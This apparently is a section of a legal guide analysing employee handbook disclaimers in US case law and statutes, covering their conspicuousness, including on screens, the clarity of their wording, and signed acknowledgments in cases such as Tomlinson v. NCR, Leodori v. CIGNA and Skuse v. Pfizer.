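Unicover dismissed Corey Loghry after she reported what she believed was a breach of its rules on trade secrets. In *Loghry v. Unicover Corporation* (1994), the Wyoming Supreme Court upheld Unicover's handbook disclaimer even though it was not in bold. Unicover had printed the disclaimer on a separate 8.5 by 11 inch sheet, which it required Loghry to sign, while the handbook was a 5.5 by 8 inch booklet. The court thought the print on the sheet was large and clear, and that the sheet's larger size made the disclaimer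 even more prominent. It reproduced the sheet in an appendix to show how forthright the disclaimer was.

Besides the sheet, Unicover included a statement near the front of the booklet, under "General Provisions", telling employees that they worked at will and that it could dismiss them with or without cause or notice. It repeated the point in the section on disciplinary warnings, where it said that it did not have to warn anyone before dismissing them. The fifth check is for this kind of repetition, which neither Mobil nor Wakefern had provided.

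On the sheet, Unicover denied making any contractual promises and said it might depart from its policies, but employees had to open the booklet to learn that their employment was at will. The court considered the two together, so the sheet's prominence seems to have helped the fuller text inside the booklet.

*Hein v. Kerr-McGee Coal Corp.* (1991) was a closer case. The coal company dismissed Kevin Hein, an electrician, after he received three corrective notices within a year. Page two of its handbook had two paragraphs of three sentences each under the heading "INTRODUCTION", and the second began, "This handbook should not be considered as a contract for employment."

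Hein argued that the sentence failed under *Jimenez*. Chief Judge Brimmer, of the same federal court, agreed that a disclaimer must be conspicuous and admitted that this one's type was the same as the rest of the text. He still upheld the disclaimer because the two paragraphs filled no more than a third of the page, with empty space around them, and the second dealt only with the disclaimer. He added that an introduction is generally important to read because it usually defines the scope of what follows.

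Brimmer first ruled in March 1990, nine days before the Wyoming Supreme Court published its first *McDonald* decision. Hein asked him to reconsider in light of that decision. Brimmer refused because the state justices had produced no majority and therefore "no clear guidance". A federal appeals court affirmed his decision in 1992.

### What separates the passes from the failures

| Decision | Where the disclaimer was | What set it apart | Result |
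|---|---|---|---|
| *Jimenez* | Under "GENERAL INSTRUCTIONS" and "CONTENTS" | Nothing | Failed |
| *Hannah* | Second page of a welcome section | Nothing | Failed |
| *Hein* | Page two, under "INTRODUCTION" | White space and its own paragraph | Passed |
| *Loghry* | Separate signed sheet, and the front of the booklet | Larger sheet, clear print, repetition | Passed |
| *Clarke* | Pages 3, 10 and 25 | Bold headings, repetition | Passed |

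In each case that passed, something on the page, such as bold type, white space or an oversized sheet, would have caught the eye of an employee leafing through the handbook. In the two cases that failed, an employee would have found the disclaimer only by reading every paragraph.

A disclaimer's position matters too, and *Arch of Wyoming, Inc. v. Sisneros* (1999) comes close to a controlled comparison. A mining company put the disclaimer on the last page of its 1989 employee handbook, then moved it to the first page in 1991. The trial judge found the 1989 disclaimer too inconspicuous and the 1991 disclaimer conspicuous enough. A jury awarded $70,000 to J. Gilbert Sisneros, a laid-off equipment operator, for breach of the contract that the 1989 handbook had created.

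On appeal, the company did not contest the finding about placement. It argued that its reservation clause, in which it reserved the right to "change, suspend, or cancel" any part of the handbook, did not need to be conspicuous. The Wyoming Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the rule on disclaimers would serve no purpose if an employer could take away job security by relying on a right that employees had no reason to notice. The same five checks therefore apply to a reservation clause.

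The heading, or the kind of section a disclaimer appears in, may matter more than judges acknowledge. The Supreme Court of Iowa, in *Anderson v. Douglas & Lomason Co.* (1995), collected eight decisions that had found a disclaimer conspicuous and four that had not. All four failures were in places where a reader would expect something else:

- a definition in a glossary
- the "CONTENTS" paragraph in *Jimenez*
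- a section headed "Revisions", on page 38 of 39
- the conclusion in *Kumpf*

Most of the successful disclaimers were at the front of the document or on a page that the employee signed. One was at the end, but directly above the employee's signature.

*Sanchez v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (1993) does not fit this pattern. Marie Sanchez's employer, a nursing centre, had given her a handbook with a disclaimer on page two under the heading "HANDBOOK DISCLAIMER". The Wyoming Supreme Court held by three votes to two that the disclaimer was inconspicuous because it was not in bold and the employer had "buried" it in introductory paragraphs. Yet a disclaimer with its own heading is surely easier to notice than the unlabelled sentence in *Hein*.

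The wording probably influenced the result. The nursing centre had written about "mutual benefit" and the "customary rights of management", but had not said plainly that it could dismiss people without cause. The *Sanchez* majority criticised the print and the language together, and may have judged the print more harshly because of the language. It also assumed that employees skim a handbook's introduction, while the *Brimmer* court assumed that they read it with care. Neither court cited any evidence of how employees actually read handbooks.

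### South Carolina's fixed form

South Carolina's legislature settled disputes over handbook disclaimers by prescribing how they must be printed. South Carolina Lawyer (2004) traces the background to *Small*, in which the state's supreme court told employers in 1987 that they could avoid a contract by inserting a "conspicuous disclaimer". But according to Mondaq's *Contract Disclaimers in Employee Handbooks Can Help Avoid Legal Liability*, judges routinely refused to dismiss claims before trial if a handbook also contained mandatory language, such as a fixed series of disciplinary steps. They thought a jury should resolve the conflict between that language and the disclaimer.

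Section 41-1-110 of the state's code covers documents that an employer issued after 30 June 2004. The state labour department reproduces it in *South Carolina Employment-at-Will Law*. A document does not create an employment contract if the employer conspicuously disclaims one, and the required form depends on the document:

- In a handbook or personnel manual, the disclaimer must be in underlined capital letters on the first page, and the employee must sign it.
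- In any other document, such as a separate policy or procedure, it must be in underlined capital letters on the first page, but the employee need not sign it.

The separate rule for other documents was added late. In February 2004, the bill before the South Carolina General Assembly (2004) still required a signature on every document. The House amended it on 3 March, and the version of that date in the South Carolina General Assembly's records has the two rules. The Senate agreed the next day. The reason was probably practical, since an employer may issue dozens of policies and would otherwise need every employee's signature on each one.

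The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises in *The State of Employment Law* that an employer whose disclaimer misses the prescribed form may still keep at-will status, but with a greater risk that a court will treat the handbook as a contract. This fits the statute, which describes when a document creates no contract but does not declare every other handbook binding.

The statute's required form may rule out disclaimers that give good notice. The hospital's disclaimers in *Clarke* would not satisfy it, because the first was on page three and its text was not in underlined capitals. Unicover's separate sheet would probably fail too. A company that squeezed one underlined line onto a crowded first page might meet the statute if the employee signed it, but the hospital and Unicover arguably gave better notice.

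### Iowa's refusal to require prominence

The Supreme Court of Iowa reached the opposite conclusion in *Anderson*. Terry Anderson lost his job at a factory after staff found a box of company pencils in his pickup truck. He said he carried the pencils to hand out to supervisors. The handbook prescribed a written warning for a first offence of unauthorised possession of company property, a three-day suspension for a second and dismissal for a third. Anderson sued because this was not his third offence.

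The disclaimer was on page 53, the last page of the handbook, two inches below the preceding paragraph. In it, the company said the handbook was "not intended to create any contractual rights in favor of you or the Company" and reserved the right to change the handbook at any time.

Before Anderson's case, Iowa's Supreme Court had never decided whether a disclaimer must be conspicuous, although the state's court of appeals had implied that it must. The Supreme Court rejected "any special requirements for disclaimers". It said a judge should read a disclaimer like any other part of the handbook and ask whether the employer clearly denies creating rights or says that it is preserving at-will employment, and whether the disclaimer unambiguously covers the promise in dispute. Anderson's employer met both requirements, so he had no contract.

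Anderson had read only the first few pages and had never seen the disciplinary steps he relied on. The court held that this did not matter, because employees should have the same rights whether or not they read the handbook. Iowa's rule isn't necessary, even if it seems fair that someone who claims the benefit of a promise he never read should also accept a disclaimer he never read. New Jersey also lets employees benefit from promises they never read, but it holds them to an unread disclaimer only if the employer made it prominent and clear.

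The difficulty is that the Iowa court asked what a reasonable employee would understand on "reading the disclaimer", which assumes that the employee got as far as page 53. The prominence test exists because many people would not read that far.

### Certainty against notice

The main argument for a fixed form is that employers need to know in advance what will work. Justice Cardine made this argument in his *Sanchez* dissent, accusing the majority of holding employers to a "secret concept of an adequate disclaimer" and inviting them to keep guessing. He feared that employers would stop issuing handbooks and that staff would lose useful information, including safety advice. The Iowa court quoted his complaint with approval.

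Cardine's remedy was less precise than his criticism. He proposed to follow a treatise that recommended disclaimers "clearly stated and conspicuously placed", which again relies on "conspicuous", the word that had caused the trouble. He also quoted a disclaimer used by the retailer Sears, which courts had repeatedly upheld. This was more useful because other employers could copy it. South Carolina's legislature went further than Cardine by describing the print itself.

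The *Sanchez* majority was "reluctant to specify language and the placement of a disclaimer", since an employer could give notice in numerous ways. A flexible standard depends on whether people would notice the disclaimer, so an employer cannot meet it in form while defeating its purpose. It also stays useful longer than a detailed rule such as the UCC's special provision for telegrams, which once helped drafters but is of little use now.

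Iowa's approach gives employers the certainty that Cardine wanted, at least on layout, and keeps judges out of arguments about borders and bold type. But it doesn't protect employees who miss the disclaimer. If an employer gains a loyal workforce because people believe its handbook, as the *Woolley* court reasoned, then it can put a clear disclaimer on the last page and still keep most of that gain.

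The older UCC definition suggests a better compromise. A legislature or court could name a few forms that always count as conspicuous, and let employers who choose another form argue that readers would have noticed it. Barnes & Thornburg reads South Carolina's statute as already working somewhat like this. But sales law itself has since moved towards the flexible standard.

### Prominence on a screen

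Employers now publish many handbooks online, where "the first page" may mean little to someone who arrives through a search or a link. The UCC's drafters faced the same problem with sales terms. Frank Sullivan, a former Indiana Supreme Court justice who helped draft the UCC's 2022 amendments, describes their solution in *New Law Amends the Uniform Commercial Code to Accommodate Emerging Technologies* (2024). The old examples about type suited paper, but companies now display terms in pop-up windows and in text that expands on the screen. So the drafters deleted the examples from the definition of "conspicuous" and put a wider set of factors in the official comments. Eleven states enacted the amendments in 2023.

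The new definition still depends on what a reasonable person ought to have noticed, but now "based on the totality of the circumstances". The law firm Cadwalader, in *On Being Conspicuous*, lists six factors from the comments:

- whether headings and text contrast with what surrounds them
- where the term is, for example at the beginning or near a signature
- whether a link to the term stands out, with text that draws attention to it
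- whether the heading or link describes the term accurately
- how much effort a reader needs to reach the term
- whether the reader must agree to the term separately

A term behind several links is less likely to be conspicuous than a term behind one. The accurate-headings factor would also have counted against the "CONTENTS" label in *Jimenez*. Cadwalader warns companies that they can no longer assume a large block of capitals will be enough, which poses a problem for a state that requires capitals by statute.

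*Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) contains the fullest recent account of how judges read a screen. Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to gym classes from ClassPass in January 2020. ClassPass paused its charges when the pandemic closed gyms, and she sued after it resumed them. The company argued that its online terms of use required her to take the dispute to arbitration. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one that she had not agreed to those terms.

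ClassPass had used a sign-in wrap, in which a website links to its terms and indicates that some action will bind the user to them, but does not make the user read them. Under California law, such terms bind a user only if the website gives reasonably conspicuous notice and the user unambiguously agrees.

On the first sign-up screen, Chabolla had to enter her email address and click "Continue". The notice about the terms was further down, below a button for signing up with Facebook. It was in the smallest type on the page, grey on white, with the links in blue. The majority thought that a user who had entered an email address would click "Continue" and read no further. It held that the notice was not conspicuous because it was too far from the relevant button, outside the user's "natural flow" and in a font "notably timid in both size and color". The court said that blue links can be enough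 on some pages, but that no single design element is adequate on every page.

On the next two screens, ClassPass had placed the notice above the button, where users had to pass it. The majority did not decide whether those notices were conspicuous, because neither specified which click would count as Chabolla's agreement. It also refused to add the screens together: "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one". This limits the value of repetition. Repeating the message strengthened it in *Clarke* because the hospital's first two disclaimers could each have stood alone.

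Judge Bybee dissented. He saw three conspicuous notices and three clicks, and he compared the screens with Ticketmaster pages that the same court had approved in 2023. Those pages also put the sentence about the terms in the smallest type. He complained that the majority was forcing companies to abandon designs the court had expressly accepted.

Only the first half of this test, notice, carries over to an online handbook. ClassPass needed Chabolla's agreement to bind her to a contract, whereas an employer uses a disclaimer to avoid forming one. But both companies benefit from text that readers may overlook, so the question of notice is the same. In a handbook, the natural place to check for a disclaimer is the screen where an employee reads the disciplinary policy. A disclaimer there, in readable type beside the procedure, is much easier to notice than a grey link at the bottom.

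Judges disagree on how strict to be. In April 2025, the Ninth Circuit rejected another sign-in wrap in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, but one judge on the panel urged the court to reconsider its approach, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*. *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025), from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, contrasts the two rulings with *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream*, a Fourth Circuit decision from the same spring. In *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, a later suit over credits that customers could not redeem, a judge ruled in ClassPass's favor, reaching the opposite conclusion from *Chabolla*, according to *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

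## Checking the wording

Employees may notice a disclaimer and still not understand what it does to them. The clarity test puts three questions to the text:

1. Would a reader without legal training learn what the company remains free to do?
2. Does the disclaimer cover the promise in dispute?
3. Does another sentence, in the same document or a related one, contradict it?

The New Jersey Courts do not require specific wording. An ambiguous disclaimer goes to a jury there, so the employer may have to go through a trial but could still win.

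### Why "this is not a contract" can fail

A lawyer knows that without a contract the at-will rule applies, so the employer can skip its own procedures. The court in *Nicosia* held that employees do not have to work that out for themselves.

The leading example is the case of Martha Preston, whom the Claridge casino in Atlantic City hired in November 1980 to supervise blackjack and baccarat games. At an orientation meeting before opening, the casino gave all employees a handbook in which it promised them "maximum job security". A separate manual set out four disciplinary steps, from a verbal warning to termination. About a year later the Claridge reissued the handbook, adding only a disclaimer, in which it denied any intention to create "a contract of employment" and described the handbook as information and direction about its policies. Nobody explained to the staff what this meant. In August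 1984 the Claridge fired Preston after a dispute with a co-worker, and a jury awarded her $67,000 for lost wages.

On appeal, Michels (1989) held in *Preston v. Claridge Hotel & Casino, Ltd* that an employer must indicate "in straightforward terms" that it can discharge the employee at will. He assumed for the sake of argument that the Claridge had unequivocally denied a contract, but objected that it had not explained how the denial affected the promise of maximum job security, which was still in the revised handbook. The jury could therefore find that the disclaimer had not ended the company's earlier obligation.

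The Claridge was in a weaker position than most employers because its first handbook had no disclaimer. The disclaimer it added later had to withdraw a promise that already bound it, which arguably calls for plainer language than preventing a promise. But Michels did not limit his rule to withdrawn promises, and neither did the Supreme Court of New Jersey when it later adopted the rule in *Nicosia*.

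The phrase "contract of employment" is also unclear because at-will employees have contracts too. A company that agrees to pay someone a wage for their work has made a contract with them, even if either side can end it at any time. Brachtenbach (1992), in *Swanson v. Liquid Air Corporation*, called the phrase "manifestly unclear" for this reason. An employee who learns that the handbook is not a contract of employment could sensibly conclude that the contract is somewhere else and that the handbook supplies some of its rules.

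Brachtenbach's remark was narrower than later quotations suggest. Liquid Air, a supplier of industrial gases, had written that only its president or executive vice-president could authorise a "contract of employment", and it argued that its other managers therefore could not have limited its right to fire people. Brachtenbach answered that the clause did not say so. The rest of the disclaimer was clearer. In it, the company denied creating any "implied or contractual duty" and said it could end employment for any reason it considered sufficient. The remark did not decide the case, which depended mainly on notice and on what the company had told its drivers elsewhere.

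### Chagares's three components

A better disclaimer describes what the employer can do. In *Nicosia*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey quoted a 1989 law review article by Michael Chagares, *Utilization of the Disclaimer as an Effective Means to Define the Employment Relationship*. Chagares recommended that employers who want to confirm at-will status include three components:

- Either party can end the employment relationship at will.
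- Either party can do so with or without cause.
- Either party can do so without prior notice.

The second and third components address different implied promises. A handbook that lists grounds for dismissal suggests that the employer needs a good reason, and "with or without cause" addresses that. One that describes a series of warnings suggests that the employer will give them before dismissing anyone. An employee could accept that the company needs no reason and still expect the warnings, so the disclaimer should also cover notice.

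The Texas Workforce Commission's *Disclaimers*, a guide for employers, has a different list. It recommends saying that the handbook is not a contract, that only certain officials can modify it by certain procedures, and that it does not alter "employment at will" status. An employer could follow all of this advice without explaining what "at will" means, which Chagares's second and third components make clear.

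A New Jersey trial court considered wording close to Chagares's in *Sinon v. Magyar Bank* on 30 May 2025. The bank had dismissed Craig Sinon after someone accused him of a crime in 2023. A jury acquitted him, and he asked for his job back. The bank had said in its handbook that it could discharge anyone "at any time with or without cause and without prior notice". The judge dismissed Sinon's claim and, according to the bank's appeal brief, found the disclaimer clear and prominent.

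Sinon's lawyer, Daggett (2025), said little against the disclaimer's wording in *Plaintiff-Appellant's Appeal Brief*. He acknowledged that Sinon's employment was at will, but argued that the bank had fired Sinon for a stated reason, which the acquittal had removed, and that the at-will rule no longer deserved the respect it once had. He also tried to find a contract in the bank's mission statement, which referred to a "fulfilling and rewarding workplace atmosphere". None of these arguments depends on an employee having misunderstood the disclaimer.

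### Tomlinson v. NCR: the same sentence, read twice

Utah's courts disagreed over a disclaimer that stated none of Chagares's components. Mitch Tomlinson had serviced cash machines for NCR Corporation for about ten years when it fired him in May 2005, saying that he had not managed his time reporting properly or improved how he handled service calls. He sued without a lawyer, arguing that NCR had skipped the steps in its Policy 210, "Addressing Misconduct and Improving Performance".

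Under that policy, poor performance "will result in" an improvement plan. The manager had to set goals and a timetable, give detailed instructions and hold follow-up sessions. If the employee did not maintain satisfactory performance, the next step was a final warning letter. Tomlinson said he had successfully completed such a plan in 2004, which suggested that NCR followed the policy.

NCR relied on a disclaimer in a bold text box at the top of the policy. The disclaimer stated that "these guidelines are not intended to be contractual in nature" and should not be interpreted as "strict rules for responses to individual activity". It added that the right response might vary, and that some circumstances might call for an immediate written warning or termination, depending on how frequent or severe the offence was.

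The trial judge ruled for NCR without a trial. McHugh (2013), in *Tomlinson v. NCR Corporation*, reversed that ruling for the Utah Court of Appeals. She agreed that a reasonable employee ought to notice the box, but she found several gaps in its wording:

- NCR had not said that employment was at will, and it could cite no Utah decision in which a disclaimer without such a statement had defeated a claim like Tomlinson's.
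- A reader could take the box to mean that NCR might skip the warning for serious or repeated misconduct, but not the improvement plan for poor performance.
- Even if NCR could skip both, nothing in the policy suggested that it could fire a full-time employee who had neither misbehaved nor performed badly.

Other parts of the manual made the last gap look deliberate. NCR had described its temporary and part-time staff as at-will employees but had not said the same of full-time staff. McHugh thought a jury could infer that NCR meant to dismiss full-time staff only for cause. Courts elsewhere, including Iowa's Supreme Court in *Anderson*, had upheld a bare denial of contractual rights, but she pointed out that the employers in those cases had not singled out some of their staff as at-will employees. Her decision therefore does not mean that such a denial always fails without an at-will statement.

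NCR appealed, and in *Tomlinson v. NCR Corporation*, Parrish (2014) reversed McHugh's decision for a unanimous Utah Supreme Court. She first addressed the inference about full-time staff, which McHugh had drawn from *Cabaness v. Thomas* (2010). In that case, a city had disclaimed any contract about salaries and benefits, but the court held it to the promises about harassment in its employee manual because the disclaimer did not mention them. Parrish explained that the city's definite promises had created that contract, and the disclaimer was too narrow to remove it. NCR's statement about temporary workers contained no promise to full-time workers, and "mere silence" could not overcome the presumption that they were at-will employees.

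Parrish held that a disclaimer does not need the "magic words" *at will* if it otherwise makes clear that the employer does not intend to make a contract or create mandatory procedures for dismissal. She thought NCR's disclaimer was so clear on this that no reasonable jury could find otherwise. She compared its wording to that of a job application that a federal court in Utah had considered in 2012, in which a city denied that any of its documents were contracts of employment and disavowed any statement to the contrary.

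Parrish was right not to insist on *at will*, a legal term that many employees would struggle to define. NCR's sentence was also better than the Claridge's. By warning that the guidelines were not strict rules, NCR told readers in ordinary English that managers might depart from the steps, which neither Mobil nor Wakefern had told its staff. But Parrish did not answer McHugh's second point. The only example in the box concerned the frequency or severity of an "offense", a word few people would apply to poor time reporting. An employee struggling to meet targets could have read it and still expected an improvement plan.

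Of the two judges, Parrish asked whether the sentence conveyed NCR's intention, while McHugh looked for other meanings that a reasonable reader might find in it. Pedersen found the same split in other disclaimer cases.

### Documents that call themselves guidelines

After *Tomlinson*, a Utah employer can write that managers "will" take a series of steps without being legally bound to follow them, but it has to state prominently that the steps are guidelines and are neither contractual nor strict rules.

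The word "guidelines" would probably not be enough on its own. Parrish relied on everything NCR had said about its guidelines, not just on the name. The gas company in *Jimenez* also called its procedures guidelines, and it lost. People normally follow a guideline unless they have a reason not to, so an employee who hears the word might expect some flexibility but would still be surprised if the company ignored the document altogether.

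NCR's sentence would be risky in New Jersey. The court in *Nicosia* counted "not contractual" as legalese, and Michels wanted employers to tell staff directly that they could be fired at will. "Not strict rules" is plain enough that it might help, but it describes how managers should use a procedure, not whether the company needs a reason to fire someone.

The label also has limited reach. NCR attached its disclaimer to Policy 210 and referred to "these guidelines", and McHugh found no general disclaimer at the start of the manual. An employee who relied on a different policy would have had a stronger argument that the disclaimer did not apply.

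### A disclaimer about the wrong subject

In *Maselli*, Valley National Bank had included almost everything Chagares recommended. It told employees that both they and the bank had an "unrestricted right" to end their employment at any time, with or without cause. Angela Maselli accepted that she was an at-will employee. She alleged that a supervisor had bullied her and that the bank had not enforced the anti-harassment rules in its Code of Conduct and Ethics. She took medical leave, returned to a different unit, and lost her job when the bank cut staff in that unit but not in her old one.

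The bank relied on one sentence at the end of the disclaimer. It had written there that nothing in the code or its other policies was "a contract of employment" or a contract for a definite term of employment. The New Jersey Appellate Division found two reasonable interpretations:

- **Any contract related to employment.** This would cover the rules on harassment. The second half of the sentence already dealt with job security, so the first half presumably meant something else.
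- **A contract to employ someone.** This would deny only job security. The heading, "Employment is at Will", and the first paragraph both concerned job security. And if the first half of the sentence were as broad as the bank claimed, the second half would have been unnecessary.

Since both interpretations were reasonable, the judges left the meaning to a jury. They did not decide whether the code contained a binding promise.

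The argument about unnecessary words is a poor guide to what employees would understand, because few people read a code of conduct assuming that every phrase adds a separate meaning. The heading is better evidence. Someone who reads that employment is at will, and then a paragraph about ending employment, will probably expect the next sentence to be about the same subject.

*Maselli* and *Cabaness* both show that a disclaimer protects an employer only against the promises it covers. Valley National Bank denied the wrong kind of contract, and the city in *Cabaness* listed the wrong subjects. Chagares's components have the same limitation because they all concern ending employment. A disclaimer built from them would cover Preston's claim to her job, but not Maselli's demand that the bank follow its rules while it employed her. The New Jersey Courts allow for such disputes in a footnote to their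 model instruction, where they tell judges to adapt the text if an employee relies on a policy other than discipline or dismissal.

A drafter can fix the problem by denying the promise instead of naming a type of contract. A law firm's note in the National Law Review suggests stating that the code contains no promises or guarantees of any kind about the terms or conditions of employment. That is much broader than the bank's sentence, but an employee could still ask whether protection from bullying is a "condition of employment". The *Woolley* formula, in which the employer "promises nothing", avoids that question.

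But a company that says its document creates no obligations may be unable to hold anyone else to it. *Have Your Cake And Eat It, Too?*, a commentary on employment law, describes how this happened to the furniture retailer Raymours in *Morgan v. Raymours Furniture Co.* (2016). Raymours had denied that its handbook was a contract, then tried to hold an employee to an arbitration policy in the same handbook. The New Jersey Appellate Division did not allow it.

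### Promises that contradict the disclaimer

A clear, broad disclaimer can still fail if the employer contradicts it. In *McDonald*, Mobil did so within a single letter. In *Swanson*, the contradiction came from a separate document.

Liquid Air had included its disclaimer in a 200-page benefits manual, which it mailed to employees. In February 1985, three managers travelled from California to Kent, Washington, to meet thirteen truck drivers who were unhappy about dispatching and seniority. Over two days, the group spent at least four hours going through a four-page Memorandum of Working Conditions. It listed a few offences, such as dishonesty and drinking on duty, for which the company could fire someone immediately, and promised "at least one warning" for all other misconduct. According to Swanson, one of the drivers, the labour relations manager said the company had written the memorandum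 specifically for them because they had no union contract. When the drivers considered joining a union that August, he told them the company would abide by the memorandum and they would not need a union.

A year after the first meeting, a colleague pushed Swanson into some lockers and Swanson put him in a choke hold. The incident lasted less than a minute. Fighting was not on the list, but Liquid Air fired Swanson without a warning and argued that its disclaimer covered the memorandum too.

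Brachtenbach, writing for six justices, refused to treat the disclaimer as "an eternal escape hatch" from promises the company later found useful to make. He held that an employer's inconsistent statements and practices can override a disclaimer, and sent the case to trial. He quoted Chagares, who had warned that detailed disciplinary procedures, exclusive lists of grounds for dismissal and assurances of job security could all override one. Chagares's article is therefore less reassuring for employers than the three components alone suggest.

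Justice Dolliver agreed that the case needed a trial but thought the majority had judged the disclaimer too harshly. He noted that the company had given it a whole page and expressly applied it to policies and procedures as well as benefits. He would have upheld it, then asked separately whether the memorandum had changed the drivers' terms. This analysis is cleaner because it does not treat a later promise as a flaw in the disclaimer.

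The facts in *Swanson* were unusually good for the employee. The promise was newer and more specific than the disclaimer, and senior managers had delivered it in person to a small group. Brachtenbach recognised that the case differed from those in which an employer puts the promise and the disclaimer in one document. But he cited decisions in which those disputes had also gone to trial.

*Tomlinson* contained a less obvious contradiction. The first policy in NCR's manual required staff to carry out each policy "as defined" unless that policy explicitly allowed flexibility. McHugh called this requirement ambiguous. It could help NCR, because the box on Policy 210 mentioned flexibility, or Tomlinson, because the box arguably allowed flexibility only for misconduct. Parrish did not mention the requirement.

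### Disclaimers, reservation clauses and hedges

Disclaimers are only one way to limit a promise. Suppose an employer writes, "We will give you a written warning before we dismiss you." The employer could weaken that sentence in any of these ways.

| Device | Invented example | What is left of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "Nothing in this handbook is a promise, and we may dismiss you without a warning." | Nothing. The employer can skip the warning without changing the policy. |
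| Reservation clause | "We may change this policy at any time." | The whole promise, until the employer changes it. |
| Hedge | "We will generally give you a written warning before we dismiss you." | A smaller promise, with exceptions that the employer has not defined. |

The main use of a reservation clause is to preserve an employer's right to change its policies for current staff. According to *Tips for Drafting Employee Handbooks*, a guide by the law firm BCLP, some courts do not allow such changes unless the employer has reserved the right to make them or gives staff something more than continued employment in return. Employers often treat the clause as if it were a disclaimer, as Wakefern did in *Nicosia*.

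A right to interpret the policy is more dangerous for employees than a right to change it. An employer that can decide what counts as a "written warning" might claim that a critical email was one. The wording of the promise would stay the same, but the employer would decide whether it had kept it.

Courts consider a hedge before they consider a disclaimer, because a hedge is part of the promise itself. They ask whether the employer promised anything definite enough to enforce, and if it didn't, no disclaimer is needed. In *Stewart v. Chevron Chemical Co.*, which Brachtenbach discussed in *Swanson*, the company's layoff policy said that "consideration should be given" to certain factors, including length of service. Washington's Supreme Court found no binding promise. "Should" could be only a recommendation, and a manager who considered a factor did not have to give it any particular weight.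 NCR had similarly hedged half of Policy 210, writing that it would "generally" respond to misconduct with a written warning or other discipline, but that poor performance "will" lead to an improvement plan. McHugh thought the first statement left NCR some discretion, and took the second more seriously as a possible promise.

Anyone who reads a hedged promise also reads the hedge, so conspicuousness is rarely a problem. But readers may overestimate how much is still promised. An employee can't tell whether "generally" means nineteen times out of twenty or barely more than half the time. The clarity test offers little protection here, because courts developed it for sentences that withdraw a promise, and a hedge leaves a vague promise in place.

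Employers can combine all these devices on one page. Converse University's *The Purpose of this Handbook* hedges by calling its contents "guidelines for some of the University's current practices". The university then reserves the right to change them as it alone thinks necessary, and denies any intention to create a contract. The sentence that comes closest to what Michels asked for in *Preston* appears only after these statements. Without using the words "at will", it tells employees that they are "completely free to leave" whenever they like, for any reason or none, and that the university has the same right to end the relationship.

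## Checking signatures and acknowledgments

Employers routinely ask staff to sign an acknowledgment of the handbook, and a South Carolina statute requires a signature on the disclaimer. The law firm Kaufman & Canoles (2014) advises employers in Virginia to print the disclaimer both in the handbook's introduction and in a receipt for staff to sign. The copy in the receipt matters because a signature proves only what is in the signed statement, and many employees have signed statements that covered much less than their employers later claimed.

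### From receipt to agreement

The statements that employers ask for fall on a scale, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Receipt.** An employee who signs for a handbook confirms having had the chance to read it.
2. **Reading.** The Virginia Department of Human Resource Management (2024) asks state employees to sign that they have "seen and read" its handbook, in which it denies making a contract. Someone who has signed this will struggle to argue later that the denial was hard to find.
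3. **Understanding.** The receipt in the Supreme Court of Iowa's *French v. Foods, Inc* (1993) included the words "I have read it and understand it". People can sincerely believe they have understood a sentence and be wrong, so this adds less than it seems to.
4. **Agreement.** In *Stowell v. Cantor Fitzgerald* (2020), a senior vice president had to scroll through an arbitration agreement and confirm in a click box that she had read and accepted it. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, held her to it.

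One form can contain several statements about different things. French agreed to comply with store policies, but only "recognized" that either side could end the employment at any time. Agreeing to follow an employer's rules does not release the employer from its own promises, so the reader needs to check what each verb applies to.

### A signed receipt without consent: Leodori v. CIGNA

The two leading New Jersey decisions on acknowledgments concern arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. Paul Leodori was an in-house lawyer at a sister company of the insurer CIGNA. In July 1998 he received a handbook called *You and CIGNA*, which required employees to take legal claims to arbitration. The handbook came with a form headed "Employee Handbook Receipt and Agreement", on which employees agreed to both at-will employment and arbitration, but Leodori left the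 signature line blank.

In August CIGNA admitted in an email to all staff that the process had been "too complicated and legalistic". It had wanted people to read the handbook "rather than tossing it in the bottom drawer". It offered a simpler form, and in September Leodori signed a form acknowledging that he had received the handbook and reviewed the material. The company dismissed him the following May, after he reported conduct by colleagues that he considered illegal. When he sued under the state's whistleblower law, CIGNA argued that he had to arbitrate.

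In *Leodori v. Cigna Corp*, Verniero (2003) ruled for Leodori on behalf of a unanimous Supreme Court of New Jersey. He found the arbitration clause clear and accepted that Leodori knew about it. But an employee gives up the right to sue in court only by "an explicit, affirmative agreement", and the form Leodori signed acknowledged only receipt and review. His signature would have been enough if the form had mentioned arbitration and stated that he agreed to it, even with the details left in the handbook.

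CIGNA also relied on *Woolley*, arguing that if a handbook can bind an employer without anyone's signature, it should also bind an employee who receives it and keeps working. Verniero replied that *Woolley* concerns what employers owe their employees, "not vice versa". CIGNA had also told staff on the handbook's opening page that it could dismiss them at any time for any reason. Because it had tried to avoid implied promises, it could not use the same doctrine to bind Leodori.

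### A click and sixty days: Skuse v. Pfizer

Amy Skuse was a flight attendant on Pfizer's corporate aircraft. In May 2016 Pfizer emailed its staff a five-page arbitration agreement, then assigned about 28,540 of them a four-slide "training" module about it. The third slide had a button marked "CLICK HERE to acknowledge" below a statement that the employee "must agree" to arbitration as a condition of employment. Anyone who stayed for sixty days after receiving the agreement would count as having accepted it, whether or not they clicked.

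Skuse completed the module in June. Pfizer dismissed her in August 2017 after she refused a yellow fever vaccine because it contained animal products, which she objected to as a Buddhist. She sued for religious discrimination. An appeals court let her case proceed, partly because Pfizer had asked her to "acknowledge" the agreement rather than agree to it.

In *Amy Skuse v. Pfizer, Inc*, Patterson (2020) reversed that decision for the Supreme Court of New Jersey and sent Skuse to arbitration. Skuse was bound because she had stayed in her job, which Pfizer had named as the way to accept, not because she had clicked. The click confirmed that she understood this. CIGNA, by contrast, had asked for a signature on a particular form, so it could not then treat the missing signature as irrelevant. Patterson agreed that "training" was the wrong word for the module, but thought its content made the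 purpose plain.

Chief Justice Rabner, the only dissenter, pointed out that Pfizer had told staff on the first slide that they would be acknowledging "receipt". He wrote that he had received and reviewed the majority's opinion and acknowledged its position, but did not agree with it. He also objected that one side cannot simply declare that the other has consented.

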